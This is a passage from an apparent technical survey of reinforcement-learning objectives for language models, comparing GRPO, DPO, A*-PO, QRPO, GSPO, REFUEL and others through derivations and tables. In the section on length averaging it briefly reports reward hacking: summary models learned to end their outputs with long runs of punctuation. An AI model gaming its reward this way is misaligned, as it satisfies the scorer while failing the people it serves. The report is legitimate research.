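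(√(m·n)/G) · (average ∇ln π of the right responses − average ∇ln π of the wrong ones).

The difference in parentheses is also the average of ∇ln π(y_right|x) − ∇ln π(y_wrong|x) over all right-wrong pairs. For each pair, DPO updates the policy in the direction of this gradient difference. GRPO and DPO differ in the positive weight they give each pair.

But the weight determines where training stops. DPO's weight falls as the log-ratio gap grows, whereas GRPO's depends only on how many responses are right, so GRPO needs clipping and the KL term to limit the change. Any update whose weights sum to zero, including those of RLOO and GVPO, is a combination of differences between pairs, so the shared direction is less distinctive than the paper's subtitle, *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, suggests.

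Two responses per prompt might therefore be enough. *It Takes Two* tests this version, called 2-GRPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it matched GRPO with groups of 16 while generating one eighth as many responses. The guide estimates that generation takes 60% of training time and that 2-GRPO makes training about four times as fast. The reduction in generation alone would make training only 2.1 times as fast, so the rest of the speedup would have to come from processing fewer responses in each update.

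A group gives no signal when its answers are all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 25%, this happens for 62% of prompts with groups of two and 1% with groups of 16. At a success rate of 5%, the figures are 90% and 44%. The guide therefore recommends groups of two for success rates between 30% and 70% and larger groups for hard problems.

Group size also changes how much weight hard prompts get. For a prompt with success rate p, the average weight on the contrast is p · (1 − p) in groups of two and approaches √(p · (1 − p)) in very large groups. A prompt with a 5% success rate therefore gets 19% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate in groups of two, but 44% in very large groups. 2-GRPO would favour problems of medium difficulty more strongly than 16-GRPO even with enough prompts to average out the noise.

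### Kimi's objective and the mean reward

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a simpler version of the squared loss for its Kimi k1.5 and K2 models. As Fawkes and Hartford describe it, the anchor is the policy π_old that generated the responses, and the loss is

(1/G) · Σ_i ( β · ln(π(y_i|x)/π_old(y_i|x)) + r̄ − r_i )².

The group's mean reward r̄ replaces β · ln Z(x). VarGrad would instead use R̄, which is r̄ − β · d̄. The two are equal while the policy equals π_old, and they stay close if the policy has moved only a little or β is small. Computing R̄ requires running the current policy on the whole group before calculating any gradient, whereas r̄ never changes and needs no log-probabilities. Using r̄ also lets training software process each response separately, which avoids the batching problem that pairs cause for REBEL.

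Gradient descent on Kimi's loss gives response i the weight r_i − r̄ − β · d_i. GVPO's weight has an extra β · d̄, which lets all the log-ratios in a group rise or fall together without penalty. Kimi's loss pulls their average towards zero, but the exact solution generally has a nonzero average, so Kimi's loss has a different optimum.

### The mean and the log-sum-exp baseline

If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean reward is 0.25. The log-sum-exp baseline, β · ln(mean of exp(r/β)), is 0.36 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.1. The baseline depends on β because it estimates the constant of the regularised problem, which the best response dominates when β is small.

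The table shows the weight on each log-probability gradient at the first step. The last column gives the success rate at which training would stop, assuming an anchor that answers correctly 25% of the time, unlimited samples from that anchor, and a fully flexible policy.

| β | Baseline | Weight on the right response | Weight on each wrong response | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean reward, fixed | +0.75 | −0.25 | 45.2% |
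| 1 | Mean regularised reward, updated | +0.75 | −0.25 | 47.5% |
| 1 | Log-sum-exp, fixed | +0.64 | −0.36 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | Mean reward, fixed | +0.75 | −0.25 | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | Mean regularised reward, updated | +0.75 | −0.25 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | Log-sum-exp, fixed | +0.14 | −0.86 | 99.99% |

With the mean baseline, the upward push on the right response equals the sum of the three downward pushes. With the log-sum-exp baseline at β = 0.1, the downward pushes add up to 2.58 and the upward push is 0.14. Training then mainly suppresses the wrong responses, and the right one gains because the probabilities must sum to one. In a language model, some of the probability the wrong responses lose can also go to responses outside the group.

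On fresh samples, the average first step is the same for any fixed baseline. But regression continues on the same data after that step, and the baseline then also determines the target. At β = 0.1, to match the targets set by the log-sum-exp baseline, the right response must become 4 times as probable and each wrong one 5,500 times less probable. A policy can meet both targets by giving the right response almost all the probability. With the mean as the baseline, the right response must become 1,808 times as probable, which is impossible when it starts at 25%. Training then reaches a compromise between the targets, with a success rate of 94.5%. GVPO and VarGrad avoid this because their baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.86 as the log-ratios change.

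Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the compromise for any fixed baseline b. If ρ is the factor by which a response's probability changes, the solution satisfies

ln ρ + τ · ρ = (r − b)/β,

where τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. With the exact constant as the baseline, τ is zero and the solution is π*. A lower baseline makes τ positive, and the term τ · ρ then holds back the responses whose probability grows most. A higher baseline makes τ negative, which amplifies those responses and makes the solution sensitive to small errors. Sakhi and colleagues regard the cautious case as an advantage, since a few lucky samples cannot dominate the update.

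They also show that estimates of the log-sum-exp baseline from small groups are biased downward, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of an average. With groups of four, a success rate of 25% and β = 0.1, the estimate averages 0.61 instead of 0.86, mainly because 32% of groups contain no right answer and give an estimate of zero. The estimate also depends on the response it is used to judge, since a right answer raises its own group's baseline. Together these effects make τ negative, even though the estimate is too low on average.

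To fix this, Sakhi and colleagues propose the baseline r̄ − β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. In the example at β = 0.1, the weights become +0.85 and −0.15, and the final success rate falls to 88%. That rate is for one anchor, and a method that moves the anchor can improve further in later rounds. Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with groups of four responses generated 32 steps earlier. Training with their baseline stayed stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while training with log-sum-exp lost reward and variety at small β. However, they used the same β for the baseline and the penalty. In practice, A*-PO and its off-policy successor OAPL use a larger β for the baseline than for the penalty, which brings the baseline closer to the mean, so the test put log-sum-exp at a greater disadvantage than those methods' own settings would.

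### Estimating the constant beforehand: A*-PO

A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025, moves the estimation to a separate stage before training. Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, so it does not change as the policy learns. The method first samples N responses to each prompt from the reference model, scores them, and stores

V̂(x) = β · ln( (1/N) · Σ_j exp(r(x,y_j)/β) ).

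This estimates the optimal value, the highest regularised reward that any policy can reach on average. The second stage fits the log-ratio of each training response to its optimal advantage, r(x,y) − V̂(x), by minimising

( β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − [r(x,y) − V̂(x)] )².

One new response per prompt is then enough, even if it is wrong. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, a wrong response gets a weight of −0.86 even without a right one to compare it with, whereas a GRPO group with only wrong answers would contribute nothing.

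Sampling eight reference responses for each prompt takes as much generation as one GRPO pass with groups of eight, so the total number of samples falls only if later passes reuse the stored values. The reference samples also have to include the rare good responses. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time. At β = 0.1 the true value is 0.54, but eight samples contain no right answer 92% of the time, and V̂(x) is then zero. A wrong response should have a log-ratio of −5.4, but the regression would leave it at zero. Pairs and groups do not have this problem, because an error in the constant shifts every response to a prompt equally and cancels.

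A larger β reduces the error. At β = 1 the true value is only 0.017, close to the estimate of zero that eight failures would give. This is another reason to estimate the baseline at a higher temperature than the penalty uses, though the result is then no longer the penalty's normalising constant.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use reference samples in a policy gradient. They need the average score of the current policy on each prompt, because that is the baseline, and they want to sample only one response per prompt. The samples that A*-PO collects also allow an estimate of the optimal policy's average score, without training that policy:

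V_β(x) = Σ_j r_j · exp(r_j/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

For reference rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this gives 0.48 at β = 1 and almost 1 at β = 0.1. The estimate approaches the reference model's success rate as β grows, so lowering β imitates how a policy improves during training. For each candidate β, BASIS refines each prompt's estimate by taking a weighted average of the rewards on the other prompts in the batch, using these estimates to set the weights. It then picks the β whose refined estimates best predict the rewards in that batch.

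Gong and colleagues measured the accuracy of these baselines on a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the average reward over 256 responses as each prompt's true value. Their mean squared error was 69% lower than that of REINFORCE++, which subtracts one average for the whole batch, and also lower than that of group means over eight responses. In training, BASIS performed nearly as well as GRPO-type methods that sample several responses per prompt, and it took substantially less time, not counting the initial sampling.

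### Learning the constant: direct reward optimisation

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) also works with one scored response per prompt, but it trains a second network V(x) to predict the constant. Both networks minimise the same loss,

( r(x,y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − V(x) )².

For a fixed policy, the V(x) that minimises the loss is the average regularised reward over the responses to x in the data. Substituting that average into the loss leaves the variance of the regularised reward, so with many responses to each prompt, DRO has the same solution as GVPO with a fixed anchor.

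With one response per prompt, the result depends on how V generalises. A network large enough to memorise the data could set V(x) equal to the regularised reward of the only response to each prompt, so the loss would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. DRO can learn only if V captures what similar prompts have in common and leaves the rest for the policy to fit. As with A*-PO, an error in V shifts the target log-ratio by the error divided by β, but in DRO the error can shrink during training. V also takes extra memory, which the other regression methods don't need because they have no critic.

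### Making the constant known: QRPO

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) changes the reward so that the constant needs no estimate. It replaces a response's score with its quantile q(x,y), the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores never tie, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original scores look like. The constant is then

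Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, β · ln Z is 0.77 for every prompt, and at β = 1 it is 0.54. The loss for a single response is the squared difference between q(x,y) − β · ln Z and β times the response's log-ratio.

A developer still has to estimate the quantiles from reference samples. An estimate from n samples is unbiased and has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. With 100 samples, the standard error is at most 0.05, and an error of that size shifts the target log-ratio by 0.5 at β = 0.1. More samples, all generated before training, make the targets more accurate. Rare high scores do not dominate the estimate as they do in log-sum-exp, because every reference response counts equally.

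The transformation also changes what the policy optimises, because QRPO ignores the size of reward gaps except where it affects rank. Doubling all the scores therefore has no effect on QRPO, whereas it doubles REBEL's targets. If the higher-scoring response always wins a comparison, a response's quantile is its win rate against the reference model. IPO uses the same reward when its opponents come from that model. At β = 0.1, even the best response can become at most 10 times as probable as it is under the reference model.

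The formula is wrong when scores often tie. If a quarter of the reference model's answers are right and the rest are wrong, the right answers have a quantile of 1 and the wrong ones 0.75. At β = 0.1, the true β · ln Z is then 0.88, but the formula gives 0.77. Using quantiles also shrinks the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.25. The method therefore suits a reward model's scores better than a pass/fail test.

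*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compares QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO (a preference loss that needs no reference model) on models of about 8 billion parameters. QRPO consistently did best on chat and coding, as measured by reward-model scores, AlpacaEval 2 (a set of automatically judged chat prompts) and LeetCode programming problems. Training on scores also produced less bias towards long answers than converting them to preferences. The comparison with REBEL does not isolate the benefit of knowing the normalising constant, because QRPO also replaces the scores with quantiles. Training REBEL on quantile gaps would separate the two changes.

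## One score for a whole response

The losses described so far give each complete response a single number. In REBEL and CoPG, that number enters a residual e, which multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. Since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, its gradient is too:

e · ∇ln π(y|x) = e · Σ_t ∇ln π(y_t|x, y_<t),

where y_t is token t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Every token gets the same factor e, whether it decided the outcome or only ended a sentence.

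A single score for the whole response suits tasks where only finished responses can be scored reliably. A test suite cannot run half a program, and a reward model trained on complete answers is unreliable on fragments. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most language-model training uses the return of the whole episode because its rewards are sparse and outcome-based.

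### Why the one-action view is exact

In most reinforcement learning problems, the environment reacts unpredictably along the way, so an agent cannot treat a sequence of actions as one large action. In text generation, the next state is always the current text with the chosen token appended (*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The prompt and the response therefore determine every intermediate state, and Gao and colleagues can treat the response as one arm of a bandit problem, though the number of arms grows exponentially with response length.

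The one-action view also loses nothing at the optimum. For a partial response s, define

V*(s) = β · ln E[exp(r/β) | s],

where the average runs over the anchor policy's continuations of s. For the prompt alone this is β · ln Z(x), and for a finished response it is the score. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all continuations gives, for each token,

β · ln(π*(y_t|s)/π_anchor(y_t|s)) = V*(s, y_t) − V*(s).

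At the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio is the change in value that the token causes. Summing these changes over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x,y) − β · ln Z(x), which the regression methods fit.

Suppose the first token determines whether an answer is right, the anchor gives the right first token probability 0.5, right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 1. The optimal log-ratio is then 0.38 for the right first token, −0.62 for the wrong one, and zero for every later token. A regression on whole responses has the same solution, but each sampled response constrains only the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so identifying which tokens matter requires comparing many responses.

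### Credit for individual tokens

If the ninth step of a ten-step proof is wrong, the proof scores 0 and its residual is probably negative, in which case training lowers the probability of all ten steps, including the eight correct ones before the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the sequence-level formulation simple and scalable but says it doesn't fully solve this problem, known as credit assignment.

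With fresh samples, the misplaced blame averages out. A token choice that doesn't affect the outcome appears in both good and bad responses, so the updates to its probability average to zero, though they still add noise. *OPPO* (2026) notes that giving every position the same advantage spreads the reward's variance over all of them, whereas token-level estimates concentrate the signal on the positions responsible for the reward.

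A pairwise loss already removes part of this noise. Its gradient contains the difference ∇ln π(y|x) − ∇ln π(y'|x), so if two responses begin with the same tokens, the gradients for those tokens cancel. If two ten-step proofs are identical until step nine, only steps nine and ten contribute to the gradient. But sampled solutions often use different wording from the first sentence onwards. The loss can then raise the probability of a correct step as worded in one response and lower the probability of the same step as worded in the other.

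According to *OPPO*, the ideal credit for a token is V_{t+1} − V_t, where V_t is the expected reward if the current policy finishes the response from step t. If the chance of success is 0.6 before the wrong step and 0.05 after it, that step gets −0.55. These credits add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start. A method that estimates them therefore divides among the tokens the same total that a sequence-level method applies to every token.

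*InT* (2026) also links outcome-only rewards to responses that become too wordy or stop too early, often without maximising the reward. It describes process reward models, which score intermediate steps, as a way to encourage the correct parts of a solution and discourage the rest.

### Length

The log-ratio of a response is also a sum over its tokens. Spread evenly over ten tokens, a target log-ratio gap of 0.5 is 0.05 per token, which makes each about 5% more probable. Over 500 tokens, it is 0.001 per token, or about 0.1%.

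Long responses therefore need only tiny changes per token, but training on other prompts can easily disturb their log-ratios. If that training makes every token 1% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 0.1 for a 10-token response and by about 5, ten times the target, for a 500-token response. When the two responses in a pair differ greatly in length, the longer one can dominate the residual for reasons unrelated to its score.

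Supervised fine-tuning usually avoids this dependence by averaging its loss over tokens. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, proposed doing the same in preference losses. They replace each response's log-ratio with its average per token,

(1/|y|) · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where |y| is the number of tokens. To justify this, they define an operation that turns a policy into one whose probability for a response is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They apply it to the reference model, solve the usual regularised problem from there, and then reverse the operation. The solution satisfies

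r(x,y) = (β/|y|) · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x),

with a new constant Z(x) that again cancels when one subtracts two responses.

Averaging changes the optimum. Writing c(x) for β · ln Z(x) and solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(x,y) − c(x))/β).

The constant c(x) is now a threshold. Responses that score above it gain probability and those that score below it lose probability, and length multiplies both effects. The table shows the result for three responses that are equally likely under the reference model. β is 1 in the standard objective and 10 in the averaged one, so 10-token responses are equally sensitive to reward in both.

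| Response | Tokens | Score | Standard optimum | Averaged optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 10 | 1 | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Good, long | 20 | 1 | 42.2% | 46.3% |
| Bad | 10 | 0 | 15.5% | 14.4% |

The standard objective preserves the original odds between two responses with equal scores. The averaged objective favors the longer of two equally good responses and would penalize the longer of two equally bad ones more. The resulting policy therefore depends on length, even though averaging makes the per-token target independent of it.

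If all responses had the same length L, averaging with a temperature of L · β would be identical to the standard loss with β. This roughly fits the results of Grinsztajn and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts. The best β they found was 0.1 for DPO and 3 for DPO with averaging, and for IPO it was 0.01 and 0.3. Both ratios are 30, somewhat below the length of most generated summaries, which was about 40 to 60 tokens.

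During the first one and a half passes over the data, the averaged versions of DPO and IPO reached higher scores than the standard versions at the same summary length, though the final scores were similar. By the end of two passes, all the models showed reward hacking, with summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation, and averaging made this worse. The same reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would prefer the averaged versions.

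Grinsztajn and colleagues also found that the IPO implementation in Hugging Face's widely used training library already averaged over tokens, although the original IPO paper did not discuss averaging. Two experiments labelled "IPO" may therefore have optimised different objectives, in which case their β values are not comparable.

### Importance ratios for tokens and for sequences

Length matters even more for policy gradient methods that use importance ratios to correct for slightly old data. Suppose the current policy makes every token 1% more probable than the policy that generated the response did. The ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, which is 1.1 for 10 tokens, 145 for 500, and about 21,000 for 1,000. REBEL and CoPG use the logarithm of this ratio, so at 1,000 tokens the same drift adds about 10 to the log-ratio instead of multiplying the gradient by 21,000.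 At β = 0.1, that shifts the residual by 1, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio, 1.01 in this example. That ratio corrects for the choice of one token but not for the changed probability of the text around it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes token ratios as biased but low in variance, and full sequence ratios as unbiased but high in variance. It proposes a cumulative token ratio, which it argues is unbiased and has lower variance than the full sequence ratio.

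*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains when token ratios are good enough. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t, the product is approximately

Π_t (1 + δ_t) ≈ 1 + Σ_t δ_t,

provided the changes are small. To this order, the token-level objective matches the sequence-level one. With ten tokens at 1% each, the approximation gives 1.10 and the exact product is 1.105. With 1,000 tokens it gives 11 instead of 21,000. The changes also partly cancel if they point in different directions. If half of the 1,000 tokens become 1% more probable and half 1% less, the full ratio is 0.95.

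### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. It keeps GRPO's group advantage Â but gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s(y) = (π(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|).

When every token has become 1% more probable, s is 1.01 at any length. GSPO clips s instead of the individual token ratios, so it keeps or drops a whole response at a time. Before clipping, the two methods weight the gradient of token t as follows:

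- GRPO: Â · (ratio of token t)/|y|
- GSPO: Â · s(y)/|y|

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. They also object that GRPO's ratio at each position relies on a single sampled token, which is too little to correct for a change in distribution and adds noise that builds up over long responses. However, a sequence ratio also relies on a single sampled response, and importance sampling always depends on averaging over the batch. GSPO's correction isn't exact either, and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* points out that taking the root biases the sequence ratio too. For the 1,000-token response, the exact weight is 21,000 and GSPO's is 1.01.

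GSPO's clipping settings may also explain its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues clipped s at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO's token ratios. With s so close to 1, the weight hardly matters, and GSPO is nearly an unweighted policy gradient that drops responses whose probability has changed too much. This rule is looser for long responses, because an average token ratio of 1.0004 gives a ratio for the whole response of about 1.5 over 1,000 tokens and about 55 over 10,000.

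The main experiment trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network, called experts, for each token. The team split each batch of responses into four smaller ones for successive updates, so the later updates used responses from a slightly older version of the model. With the same compute and number of prompts, GSPO reached higher training rewards than GRPO and did better on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

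Mixture-of-experts models are an especially hard case for token ratios. After one update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response had changed, which made individual token probabilities jump. GRPO converged properly only when the team stored the old policy's choice of experts and reused it, which required extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without this, because the jumps largely average out over a response.

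The method's developers obtained these results on one model. GSPO also beat GRPO when Zhang and colleagues tested GVPO on a model that is not a mixture of experts, which provides some outside support. Neither experiment shows that credit should go to whole responses, because GRPO and GSPO both give every token in a response the same advantage and differ only in how they correct for old data. Zheng and colleagues also describe GSPO-token, a variant that keeps the sequence ratio but allows a different advantage for each token.

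*HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire reasoning trace as one unit. It proposes importance sampling over segments instead, and derives the segments from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

### Conversations: REFUEL

The one-action view stops being exact when someone else speaks during the episode. The closed-form optimum reweights complete conversations, including the user's turns, by their scores, but a policy chooses only its own words. It can influence the user's reply through what it writes, but after it writes a message, it cannot change how likely each possible reply is.

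Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, therefore made each of the model's turns a separate action. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. Let the current policy π_t talk with a user, real or simulated, up to a randomly chosen turn. Call the conversation so far s.
2. Sample two replies, y and y', at that point.
3. Continue both conversations to the end with π_t, and score each one as a whole.
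4. Apply REBEL's squared loss to the two replies given s, with the difference between the final scores as the reward gap.

The final score depends on chance because the user might react differently next time. But its average is the reply's expected future reward, and a squared loss fits the average of its targets, so REFUEL assigns credit to single turns without a critic or a reward model for partial conversations. Only the chosen turn's tokens get a gradient, but they all share the same residual.

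The regret bound resembles REBEL's. For H turns and T rounds, the shortfall is at most on the order of H · √(1/T) + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε), where ε is the regression error and C_y measures how well the policy's replies cover good ones. The new factor, C_s, measures how well the training conversations cover the conversations a good policy would have. If the training conversations come from a stored dataset, the model may get little training on situations that its own earlier replies create.

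Gao and colleagues tested the method by training Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' outputs with the original model's on 500 prompts. Comparing the REBEL variants in the table separates the effect of new conversation histories from the effect of training on every turn. All four rows use newly sampled replies, and the last row shows REFUEL after two rounds.

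| Method | Earlier turns | Trained turn | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | From the dataset | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | From the dataset | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | From the current policy | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | From the current policy | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Each change raised the average by about 2.5 points, regardless of which was made first. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so no single gain is conclusive, but DPO and RLOO also improved with either change. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model had higher win rates at turns 4 and 5 than the 70-billion-parameter model that simulated the user, although it was far behind on the first turn.

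Another test took the users' questions from existing datasets, so they did not depend on the model's answers. On one dataset, UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, against 73.4% for REBEL trained on the last turn with new histories. REBEL trained on any turn with stored histories won only 34.4%, less than half its rate when trained on the last turn alone. On the other dataset, Anthropic HH, the same change lowered REBEL's win rate only from 79.6% to 78.6% and raised RLOO's from 74.5% to 76.2%. Training on any turn with stored histories therefore helped in some tests but greatly lowered the win rate in one. REFUEL, which uses histories from the current policy, had the highest win rate on both datasets.

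### Labels for individual tokens: TOPL

For some tasks, the training data can show exactly where a response goes wrong. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of summaries into which a language model had inserted factual errors. Tokens inside the inserted errors are labeled bad and all others good, which gives about 2.9 million labels.

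Token-level off-policy labelling (TOPL) attaches a small classifier to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict each token's label, while a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights) changes the layers below. It does not train log-ratios. After training, the developer discards the classifier, merges the adapter into the model, and generates text with the original output layer. The classification task therefore changes the internal representations the model uses to generate text.

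Huang and colleagues built SOPL, a sequence-level counterpart to TOPL that classifies the whole summary as faithful or corrupted. They also compared TOPL with DPO, supervised fine-tuning and three other token-level methods. A separate model scored factuality from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average score on 11 summarisation datasets not used in training.

| Method | Unit of the training signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
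|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | Token | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| TLDR | Token | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Unlikelihood training | Token | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Token-level DPO | Token | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Token | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | Response | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| SOPL | Response | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |

TOPL beat SOPL by 0.024 to 0.048 and DPO by 0.006 to 0.028. On Qwen and Gemma, the comparison with SOPL is slightly confounded because SOPL's adapter also covered the final layers, and Huang and colleagues found that training those layers helped TOPL little or even hurt it. TOPL's lead over SOPL was largest on Llama, where both adapters covered the same layers.

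However, a finer signal alone was not enough. Token-level DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all three models. On Llama, unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad tokens, slightly outperformed TOPL. On held-out summaries from the training dataset, TOPL was the best method for Qwen, but on Gemma it scored 0.812 compared with 0.848 for DPO.

Random labels lowered performance substantially on Llama and Gemma, as expected if the labels carried the useful information. But Qwen still improved on its starting point with random labels, so part of its gain may not come from credit assignment. TOPL also did best in a machine translation test with Qwen, scoring 0.930 on new text compared with 0.919 for supervised fine-tuning, but the reported results don't include DPO or SOPL. Huang and colleagues suggest reasoning as a future application but did not test it.

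### When finer credit has helped

In mathematics and programming, usually nobody has marked the wrong step, so a method has to estimate where it is. PPO uses a critic for this, but the critic's estimates were not good enough to beat RLOO's single advantage per response in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues. Better estimates can help. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which replaces the critic by generating K continuations from a partial solution and using their average reward as the value of that point. VinePPO improved on its PPO baselines on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, but the number of extra continuations grows with K times the length of the response. Generating eight continuations at each of 1,000 tokens would require 8,000 continuations for a single response.

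REFUEL's sampling scheme would need less sampling, because it branches at only one random point per conversation. Its derivation doesn't require that point to be the start of a turn, so a developer could also branch in the middle of a proof. But a single pass/fail result after each branch is a noisy target. For a mistake that cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.05, the difference between two such results has a standard deviation of 0.54, about as large as the effect. Most steps matter much less. For a step that raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.52, a developer would need about 1,250 pairs of continuations to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

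TOPL didn't have this noise because its dataset recorded where the errors were. REFUEL had only five turns to distinguish, and each could change the rest of the conversation. A long solution with one final pass/fail result has neither advantage, and a developer with a fixed budget may learn more by sampling more complete responses than by locating the error in each one.

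## Stability: old data, falling probabilities and the strength of the penalty

Researchers call a training run unstable when its scores suddenly drop or its output turns into nonsense, but the causes differ. The gradient can be so noisy that individual updates are mostly random. One update can move the policy too far. The responses can come from an older model, so that even the average update points in the wrong direction. Good responses can also lose probability while the loss keeps improving. Fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, importance ratios remove the bias of old data but add noise.

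### Noise and step size

A regression on log-ratios contains no importance ratio, so a response cannot dominate a batch just because its probability has grown many times over. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, measured the effect of unlimited ratios. They trained Llama 3 8B on stored solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. As the policy moved away from the model that had written the solutions, the average gradient norm grew. This did little harm at first, because the training software scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1. When they raised that limit to 100 and used a dataset with 60% wrong answers, 31% of the trained model's solutions contained bad reasoning, compared with 12% before training.

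Clipping limits the ratios, but PPO then learns nothing from responses whose ratios fall outside the limits. In the same series of experiments, PPO made little progress during one pass over the stored solutions, because the ratios for most of them soon left the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was rare, but they trained on fresh responses.

Neither approach prevents a large first step. At the start of a batch every ratio is 1, so the clip is inactive and REBEL's first step is an RLOO step. The approaches differ after that. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection as Gao and colleagues, that the clip, unlike a regression, cannot bring back a policy that has already gone too far. But its mathematics runs also capped the length of the gradient at 0.001 for both methods, so they do not show that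 this corrective pull is enough on its own.

### Small mismatches that accumulate

Even responses from the newest policy are slightly off-policy, because developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Rounding differences alone can give the two programs different probabilities for the same weights, and quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) widens the gap. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains why policy gradients are so sensitive to this gap.

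Let q be the model that generates the text, g the gradient of the next token's log-probability under the model in training, and r the reward. At any point in a response, the average policy gradient update splits into two parts:

E_q[r · g] = E_q[r] · E_q[g] + Cov_q(r, g).

The covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call it the signal and the other part drift. Drift depends on the rewards only through their average and pulls the policy towards q. It is zero on exactly on-policy data, because E_q[g] is zero.

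In the three-response example, with a uniform policy and a stored dataset that is 70% C, the policy gradient without a baseline raised the probability of C, the worst response. The table splits that update into the two parts.

| Part of the update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Signal | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| Sum | −0.08 | −0.16 | +0.24 |

The signal has the right sign for all three responses, and the drift outweighs it.

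Drift towards a fixed dataset is limited, because the policy can at most copy the data. But in online training, the generating model is a slightly distorted copy of the policy. Suppose quantisation always gives a certain token 1% too much probability. The policy moves towards that value, the developer copies the new weights to the generator, and quantisation adds another 1%, so the error compounds even though each addition is small.

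Marek and Ryabinin tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and slightly altered the weights of the copy that generated the responses. In online training, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable and rewards with the group mean subtracted were the most stable. In offline training, only rewards of 1 and 0 were stable. This fits the theory, because drift is proportional to the average reward, and subtracting the mean reduces that drift. Some drift remains at individual positions because the expected advantage is still positive halfway through a promising solution and negative after a mistake.

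CoPG's baseline, which is one number per prompt, has the same limitation. It removes drift entirely for single-token responses, but in longer responses some drift remains at individual positions until the policy reaches the optimum, where every weight is zero.

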